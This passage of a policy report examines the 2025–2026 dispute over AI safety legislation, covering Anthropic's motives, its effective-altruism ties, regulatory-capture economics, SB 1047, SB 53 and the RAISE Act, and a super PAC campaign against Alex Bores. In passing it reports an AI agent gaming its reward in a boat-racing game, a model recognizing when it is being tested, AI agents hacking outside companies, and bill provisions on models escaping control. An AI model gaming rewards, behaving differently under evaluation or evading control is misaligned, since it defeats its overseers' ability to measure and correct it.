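### Who provoked the super PAC?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, has argued that investors and executives created Leading the Future in direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. If Anthropic had not tried to advance those laws, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily", as Rogelberg reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

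The dates are partly consistent with this. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and published its transparency proposal. But Anthropic did not endorse SB 53 until September, so that endorsement can't have prompted the launch. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the super PAC's main funders, had also fought SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic was asking for a weaker bill. The super PAC's founders also had a model in Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz partly funded and that had spent heavily on the 2024 elections.

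Amodei instead blamed AI safety advocates for the opposition. In his December post he wrote that they had pushed too strong a bill in 2024 and made it too partisan on social media, and that this had unintentionally helped create the lasting coalition against regulation that Anthropic spent 2025 and 2026 fighting. He and Kovacevich agree that supporters of regulation provoked the industry, but disagree about which ones. Neither mentioned that companies and investors with a great deal of money at stake might have organized against any serious rules, whoever proposed them.

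### Does Anthropic believe its own warnings?

"Fear-mongering" can mean that Anthropic does not believe its warnings, or that it believes them but exaggerates.

The founders' earlier work is good evidence that they believed AI would be hard to control. In December 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The system was supposed to finish the race but was rewarded for its score. It scored higher by driving in circles, hitting the same target again and again while the boat crashed and caught fire. Clark recalled Amodei saying that the boat "explains the safety problem". Earlier that year, Amodei was also a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper on how AI systems can go wrong by accident. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, and no state was considering an AI safety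 bill in 2016, so neither could have motivated this work.

Amodei has given the same concern as his reason for leaving OpenAI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he and his co-founders had not felt OpenAI's leaders were taking the dangers seriously. As evidence of Anthropic's commitment, he cited its early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. This is the company's own account, and interpretability research may also help it build better products. A founder who was sincere in 2016 could have become less so once he was running a company worth many billions.

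Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to restrict sales to firms under Chinese control, which cost it significant revenue in the short term. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Both decisions suggest that the company will give up money for its stated principles. They are weaker evidence about its support for AI safety bills, because neither the Chinese firms nor the Pentagon had asked it to change its position on those bills.

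According to 凤凰网, Amodei wrote that an investor, whom he did not identify, had made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 altogether. He also attributed some of the government's hostility to the company's campaign for state laws. The hostility has other possible causes. Before the 2025 exchange, he had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", which would probably have made him unpopular in the White House even if he had never mentioned AI safety.

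The company also gains from its reputation for caution. A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier known for being careful, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work there. Even the warnings could be advertising, since they imply that the product is extremely powerful. Amodei reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months before his October 2025 statement. The warnings evidently did not prevent this growth, but that does not show they caused it, since many customers bought Claude because it was good at writing software.

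Critics also ask why people who fear this technology are building it. Amodei answers that Anthropic can reduce the risk "for everyone in the industry" (quoted in Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). That answer is convenient for a company that sells AI, but it is coherent, and it depends partly on Anthropic persuading governments to regulate its competitors as well as itself. Someone who sincerely held this view would lobby for rules, and so would someone who wanted regulatory capture, so the lobbying does not show which motive Amodei has.

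The complaint about exaggeration has more merit. As evidence that the "pile of clothes" was coming to life, Clark cited a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown more signs of recognizing its situation in tests. The finding is real and awkward, but it does not show that a machine has come alive, and Clark said his policy ideas did not depend on whether AI was self-aware. A reader who read only the bedroom story could easily believe more than Clark had shown.

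Later events better supported his underlying worry that developers cannot fully predict what their systems will do. By the following September, AI agents had hacked outside companies in several incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents did not cause anything like the catastrophes that Anthropic has warned about, so its larger warnings remain forecasts.

### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

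The administration also attributes Anthropic's conduct to ideology. The company has real ties to effective altruism, and its leaders have tended to play them down.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Daniela. Moskovitz and FTX were early investors in Anthropic. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders.

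Asked about effective altruism, Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said he is not a member. These denials may all be true, since nobody has to declare membership in the movement. But on their own they give a misleading picture of how the company began, and critics are right to mention that history.

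That history also weakens Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's founders spent time with people who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe long before the company had anything to sell, which makes it more likely that their own fears are sincere, even if mistaken. An opponent can still argue that sincere people might write a law that suits their company, but would need evidence from the law itself.

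### The campaign of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Trump responded on September 14, telling Huang that robots would not take over and that "The whole thing is a hoax". In a social media post he compared the fears to "Russiagate", his name for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia.

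The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X the same week. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini also quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Hegseth was referring to Anthropic's limits on military uses of its models, which are a separate issue from AI safety bills. A person could oppose a supplier's restrictions on the Pentagon and still want the supplier to report dangerous incidents.

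About a week later, a memo began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and counted Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement. He or she called Amodei's family connections "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, and brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried.

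Some of these charges rest on real features of effective altruism. Many of its followers care about animal welfare, and 70% of those who took a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left. But the movement grew from an organization that two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started in 2009, so calling Amodei a founder is an exaggeration. The memo did not directly connect him to its claims about abortion, veganism or the rights of digital minds.

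The memo helps explain why Trump's allies singled out Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that these allies saw him as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Forlini argued more broadly that opponents of regulation were using a culture war to discredit concern about AI before it led to laws.

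Dislike of the movement extended beyond Trump's allies. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and the White House were also coming to see AI executives in general as a serious political liability.

### After rival companies backed a slowdown

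Sacks originally accused Anthropic of using fear to hold back its competitors. That accusation became harder to sustain once the leaders of competing companies, including Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk, had also called for slower development. Musk's change was the most striking, because he had endorsed Sacks's side of the argument eleven months earlier.

Critics could still say that the largest companies wanted to protect themselves as a group, and many switched to that charge. But it needs different evidence and gives no reason to single out Anthropic. Amodei remained the main target anyway, partly because Trump's circle regarded him as the chief spokesperson for AI safety and partly because he had fought with the administration before. Anthropic had also been the only major AI lab to back SB 53, as Nolan noted, so some of the attention was reasonable.

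Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, made a better argument in September when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt recounted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that safety was the developers' job and that the public alarm was "becoming a panic".

This is a fair test of sincerity, because a company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can decide not to train it. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone will lose customers and staff to its rivals, and one of them will build the dangerous model anyway. This is a good reason to want a law that binds everyone, but a company should still take the precautions it can take alone without falling far behind.

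### The dispute over Amodei's pacing proposals

Amodei published a more detailed plan on November 30. He had argued in June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were moving far too slowly for a technology that improves so fast. His new plan had five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
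- Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop the next one.
- The government could block the training or release of a model it found too dangerous.

Terry wrote that Anthropic had already adopted some of these measures voluntarily, which partly answers Sacks's question from September. She also said the plan had a chilly reception outside the company. But VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders wanted labs to prove that their safety measures worked before building smarter systems. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for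 limits* (2026).

He had made the same accusation in October 2025, but this plan was very different from SB 53. Officials with the power to block releases could protect existing companies by using it against newcomers. They could also use it against Anthropic, and the first officials to hold it would belong to an administration that had spent much of the year attacking the company. A firm that expected to control its regulator would be very unlikely to ask for one at that time. The effect of the waiting period is harder to judge. If only the most advanced developer had to wait, its rivals could catch up, but if everyone had to wait, the leader might keep its lead.

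Amodei wrote in his December post that he had read economic theory on regulatory capture during the fight over SB 1047. He concluded that capture does occur in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense. He did not give his reasons. He admitted that Anthropic was not free of bias and described one case in which its view of a good law might look self-serving.

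The case concerned how the government should block a model. Some safety advocates want officials to have broad discretion, while Amodei prefers a set procedure, such as going through the courts. He argued that agencies with unlimited discretion often approve things too easily because nobody makes them justify their decisions, and that agencies are more rigorous when they must explain themselves to a judge. Anthropic's draft federal bill had raised similar suspicions. It leaked in October and put the company on the defensive, as Gold reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026). Amodei named no agency that fits his description, so his claim needs more evidence. Court review could make officials more careful, as he says, and it would also give Anthropic a way to challenge an unfavorable decision by an administration that dislikes it.

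## Whether the bills favored the largest AI companies

Part of David Sacks's charge against Anthropic was that AI safety bills would burden startups and leave the largest companies with less competition. Whether that is true depends on which companies the bills cover and how much compliance costs them, not on what Dario Amodei believes.

### When a company gains from regulation

In 1971 the University of Chicago economist George Stigler proposed that industries often seek regulation, which economists had tended to explain as a government's response to market failures. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

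Stigler did not have to assume that officials were corrupt. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that a change in an environmental rule can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a few companies and cost each citizen very little. This gives the companies a strong reason to organize that most citizens lack.

Stigler listed four favors an industry can get from government: subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads mostly hauled freight too far for trucks to compete. Road quality also affected the limits, and it is a good public reason for having them.

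Critics of AI safety bills mainly worry about limits on new competitors, but a rule can also weaken competitors already in the market. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs". A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise more and it wins enough of their customers. In an older example from coal mining, large mechanized mines could afford an industry-wide wage increase more easily than small mines that used more labor per ton, so they had a reason to agree to one.

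An AI company that already leads the market therefore gains from a safety bill only if the profit it takes from hampered rivals exceeds its own cost of compliance:

net gain = profit taken from rivals − own cost of compliance

A bill that exempts small AI companies doesn't help a large one take business from them. The large company may even lose business, because it has to pay to comply while its exempt rivals can keep their prices down.

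### Who the bills cover

The bills define their scope by computation, money or both, and their sponsors often changed the definitions before a final vote.

| Bill | Scope | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first versions (early 2024) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much; no minimum cost | Certify before training that the model will lack hazardous capabilities, or adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down; report incidents |
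| SB 1047, as passed (August 2024) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly outside audits and incident reports; no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 (2025) | Full duties for developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue; lighter duties for smaller developers with such a model | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
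| RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models | Safety protocol and incident reports within 72 hours; no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same computation and revenue lines as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (leaked October 2026) | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Outside evaluation and security measures; a court could block a dangerous model |

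The changes to SB 1047 made a large difference to startups. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, compare the final definition with one from May 2024, which covered any model likely to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final bill dropped the comparison with 2024 models and added the $100 million minimum. Small companies had good reason to fear the early wording, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance for less money. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a developer could match a $100 million model for $10 million a year later and $1 million the year after that.

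SB 53 protects small companies more firmly, because its full duties depend on revenue as well as computation. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested applying such duties to companies with about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). The law exempts more companies than that proposal would have, including well-funded labs with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If it trained a model above the computation threshold while it had no revenue, it would face only the lighter duties.

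The think tank CSIS points out that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that provide computing power, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing power, so SB 1047's duties on computing providers would have applied to some of the largest companies in the industry.

The main House bill of 2026 sets different requirements for developers of different sizes. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, every developer of such a model would have to report on its models and on incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The bill has a further category for very large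 developers.

### What compliance costs

Suppose complying with a law like SB 53 costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 1% for one earning $500 million. A startup below the law's threshold would have no compliance costs.

The relative burden is therefore heaviest just above the threshold. A company earning $499 million could owe the whole $5 million after winning one more customer, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold. Legislators can reduce this problem by phasing in the duties, as the FRONTIER Act does to some extent.

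Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a company can afford. A $5 million cost would equal 10% of revenue for a developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue threshold. But that developer would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year, so the cost would raise its annual AI spending by at most about 1.5%.

The burden on the $500 million company might not help the $10 billion company much. Suppose the smaller company raises its prices by 1% to cover the cost and loses 3% of its sales, or $15 million. If the larger company wins a third of those sales and keeps half as profit, it gains $2.5 million. That is half of what it spends on compliance, so it would need two such rivals to break even. Customers might switch more readily than this, but the leading company would still gain little from a mild law.

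The result changes if the leading company already does most of what the law requires. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. Anthropic's extra cost could then be far below $5 million, and a small gain from rivals would make the law profitable for it. The losers would mainly be large developers that had published less about safety, not startups. This is the most plausible way for Anthropic to profit from SB 53, but the gain would probably be small, because those developers could copy what Anthropic publishes.

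Published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI laws are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality-management system that the EU's AI Act would require for uses such as hiring, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Testing a frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons would probably cost much more, so these figures are useful mainly as a rough guide to the cost of paperwork.

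Penalties can also favor large companies. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the federal draft of June 2026 allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. The maximum fine for one day would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.01% for one with $10 billion.

SB 1047 tied its heaviest penalties to the cost of the computation used to train the model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed penalties that grow with a company's global revenue. A large company that wanted to hurt smaller rivals would have done better to ask for flat fines.

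### Where other companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that the bill would slow progress and push companies out of California, and that Congress should regulate instead. Meta was especially concerned about how the bill would affect its practice of releasing models for anyone to download. Y Combinator organized a letter against the bill from more than a hundred startups. Elon Musk of xAI was the bill's clearest supporter among the heads of leading AI companies.

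AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts this campaign with the federal government's earlier cooperation with industry on AI safety. It argues that large parts of the industry fought even a narrow bill "with all their might" once California proposed binding duties.

The companies objected less to SB 53. Large business and technology groups still opposed it, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under a European code. After he signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz gave it some credit for considering startups but disliked that a state was regulating how companies develop AI.

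Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, campaigned against New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI welcomed the milder version that Hochul signed. Microsoft took little visible part in the fights over these state bills, and xAI said much less about SB 53 and the RAISE Act than Musk had said about SB 1047.

The leading companies and the startup groups were further divided by the time Illinois passed its audit law in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the American Innovators Network, a startup group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the two endorsements as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be hard. It also noted that the law covers only the largest developers, so few of the startups in the network would have to comply soon.

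Companies rarely pay to defeat a law they expect to profit from, so the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 is good evidence that they expected the bill to cost them more than they could gain at their rivals' expense.

Startups could still have had reason to fear the bill despite these companies' opposition, because a law can hurt large and small companies at the same time. The opposition does not show whether Anthropic would have gained while its largest competitors lost, or whether the bill would have made anyone safer. Some of the companies may have opposed it because they hoped for a weaker federal law.

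A leading company's endorsement is just as ambiguous. OpenAI may have supported the Illinois law because complying would cost it little, because the law would burden rivals, or because OpenAI thought it was a good law. The first explanation fits the company's record best, since OpenAI had fought the strictest state bill and been more open to milder ones.

### The best evidence for capture

Critics have had five reasonable grounds for thinking that AI safety bills would help the largest companies.

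Many startups build on open-weight models like Meta's. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for its model and any "derivatives" of it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a derivative was an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. If a startup had made modest changes to a Meta model, Meta rather than the startup would therefore have been responsible for the modified version.

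This protected startups from direct duties but left an indirect risk. If Meta feared liability for what others did with its models, it might have stopped releasing them, and startups would have had to buy access from companies such as OpenAI. Limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control did not remove this risk. The objection was sound for SB 1047, though nobody can know how Meta would have reacted. It is much weaker against SB 53, which does not make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models.

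A large developer could try to write contracts that make its customers pay if something goes wrong, and a startup with no bargaining power might have to accept. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for violating the bill onto someone in exchange for access to a developer's products.

Opponents of these bills often prefer to regulate the uses of AI instead of its development, but this would place more of the duties on startups that build products for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a specific field. In this model, weak rules that covered only the second company could make the final product less safe. Appropriate standards for both companies led to better safety and performance than no regulation. The result depends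 on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that regulating only startups might harm safety as well as competition.

Ball argued that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover a much wider range of models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He preferred regulating companies as a whole to regulating individual models.

SB 53 partly does what Ball wanted, because even a company that can buy computing power cheaply avoids the full duties until its revenue reaches $500 million. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its computing threshold starting in 2027. A growing company will eventually cross any fixed threshold, but a company with $500 million in revenue is no longer small, and legislators can raise the threshold if too many companies reach it.

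A licensing agency that decides who may train or release a model can keep new companies out, which is one of the favors on Stigler's list. OpenAI and Microsoft both proposed licensing in 2023, when they already led the market, so critics were right to be suspicious. A commenter in *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a discussion of a 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, compared the bill's proposed agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the commenter blamed for stopping nearly all construction of nuclear plants in the United States. The comparison is not conclusive, because high building costs and public fear after accidents also held back nuclear power, but a slow licensing agency would hurt a young company that is running out of money.

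This argument applies to Schiff's MONITOR Act but not to the state bills. The act's supporters should have to explain how a new company would get approval quickly.

The best data on how technology regulation affects competition come from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. A week after enforcement began, websites had cut their use of these companies by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small companies, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to other companies. Overall, these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising.

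Another study, by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's Play store to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half.

These are strong reasons not to impose costly duties on every company. The GDPR largely did so, covering almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data and giving small ones only limited relief. SB 53 and the RAISE Act as signed exempt small companies from most duties, so they should affect competition much less.

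Exempting small companies might not remove the problem entirely. If a hospital's lawyers prefer AI suppliers that answer to a state safety law, they could choose a large company over an exempt startup. The startup would lose a customer even though it had no compliance costs. A legislator worried about this could let small companies opt in to the rules.

Dickinson thinks legislatures should mostly avoid writing laws for new technologies. He argues that the "Googles and Facebooks of the world" can shape such laws because a few companies gain a lot from favorable rules while the costs are spread across many people, and that courts can handle most harm with general legal principles. Relying on courts would avoid some of the dangers of licensing. But lawsuits are expensive too, and a large company can afford better lawyers than a startup, so this approach does not guarantee equal competition.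 Courts also settle most disputes only after someone has been harmed, which is a serious disadvantage if the harm is a biological attack.

### Objections to Anthropic's draft from both sides

Anthropic's proposals for federal rules drew criticism in 2026. When Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Safety advocates said the draft bill that leaked in October was too weak, and Sacks said it would cover too many companies.

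Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger would have to meet SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other agencies could not suspend a model. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

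Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the models. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the company's draft bill unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder than it already was for a court to restrict a frontier model.

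Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good security requirements and provisions on models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's framework from June, four months earlier. In it, Anthropic warned that companies might shop for lenient evaluators. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and it recommended exploring a licensing system for evaluators. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals. The requirement to go to court was less of a change, because the framework had listed it as one way to limit an agency's power.

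Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company would revise the language on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the courts' role because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it. He agreed it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm.

Mowshowitz replied that officials should be able to take down a dangerous model and argue about it in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

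His and Hashim's criticisms support a charge of self-interest, but not the one Sacks usually makes. Lenient auditors and a high burden of proof would help every developer the bill covers, including OpenAI and Google, and would not make things harder for startups. If Anthropic was using the draft to serve itself, the most likely benefit was lighter oversight of its own models.

Sacks objected to the bill's scope, an objection that does not depend on who drafted it. He asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs still the frontier?", referring to the number of operations in a training run. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

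Sacks had a point about the threshold, because one set at 10^25 operations would cover many models that were no longer at the frontier by late 2026. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that about 20 models had already been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, while none was known to have passed 10^26.

However, the number of models a bill covers can differ from the number of companies it covers. Amodei had proposed applying the rules only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A bill with that condition could not cover most of Silicon Valley, but Sacks's warning would be accurate for a bill without it, since falling costs would soon bring much smaller developers above the threshold. Sacks could have asked for the condition to be included in the bill.

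Anthropic's proposal also needs a clearer rule about fine-tuning. The June framework applies to companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations. It does not specify whether this includes a company that downloads such a model and trains it a little further. SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and a federal bill could do the same.

The lower threshold has a good safety rationale. In December 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them advanced the frontier. All of these models would fall below the threshold for a frontier model in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. A developer with even one model above the threshold would still have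 duties under SB 53, but it would not have to publish the law's reports for models below the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos had warned about this problem two years earlier. A developer can reuse an existing model to train a new one, which they estimated could cut the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. The developer can also have a model use more computation on each answer instead of in training. A threshold of 10^26 operations will therefore miss some very capable models.

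What Anthropic published about its own models complicates the case against the company. After endorsing SB 53, it proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, which would cover many more of its own models. A company that wanted to escape the rules would not do that, even though a critic could say Anthropic endorsed the bill knowing that few of its future models would count as frontier models. The lower threshold would also cover some competitors, mainly companies with large revenues that train somewhat smaller models. Whether Anthropic would gain depends on how much the duties cost those competitors, and the draft's lenient audits would keep that cost low.

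### Capture through weak rules

Researchers who study capture in AI policy have mostly worried about too little regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized certain goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the influence companies gain from their status, and seven mentioned the media.

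These figures show how many of the 17 experts, a small sample, raised each kind of influence. They don't measure how well each kind works. The concern about giving certain goals too much weight could apply to AI safety bills if they lead legislators to neglect privacy or discrimination. But Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking too much regulation, while the experts mostly feared too little regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also treats capture as interference by the industry in the rules meant to govern it.

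Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and independent funding for work on AI. Donor-funded fellowships in Congress could provide some of that expertise, but a fellow whose salary depends on a donor with strong views about AI is independent only of the companies, not of the donor.

Talk about safety can help a company avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and methods for aligning AI with human intentions to influence the law. For example, a company might cite its own safety tests to argue that legislators need not require any, or persuade legislators to make those tests the legal standard.

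SB 53 is open to this criticism because each large developer writes the safety framework that the law requires it to follow. A vague framework contains fewer promises that the company could break. The law still improves on voluntary commitments, because a developer that ignores its published framework now risks a fine. The Illinois audits go further because someone outside the company checks whether it has kept its promises.

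The same concern applies to OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal rules. Its outside evaluators could not block a model's release, and policymakers would still have to create most of what the system needs to work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

A weak federal law is more valuable to the companies it covers if it preempts stricter state laws, because it saves them the cost of complying with those laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the House draft of June 2026 could have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois for three years. A large developer could benefit from such a law without taking customers from startups. A legislator who worries about regulatory capture therefore has good reason to examine a bill's preemption clause as closely as its effects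 on small companies.

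## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Opponents of AI safety bills have mostly questioned supporters' motives in essays, posts and interviews. In 2026, a super PAC made similar charges to voters in a roughly $8 million campaign against Alex Bores, the state assemblymember behind the RAISE Act. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, to succeed the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. He lost to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher, by about 4,300 votes.

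### Leading the Future chooses its first target

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, where Bores used to work. From the start, the group promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China, "and those who support that agenda", according to a press release quoted by Fortune (2025). Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, warned of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down.

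The group also works through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Think Big ran the ads against Bores.

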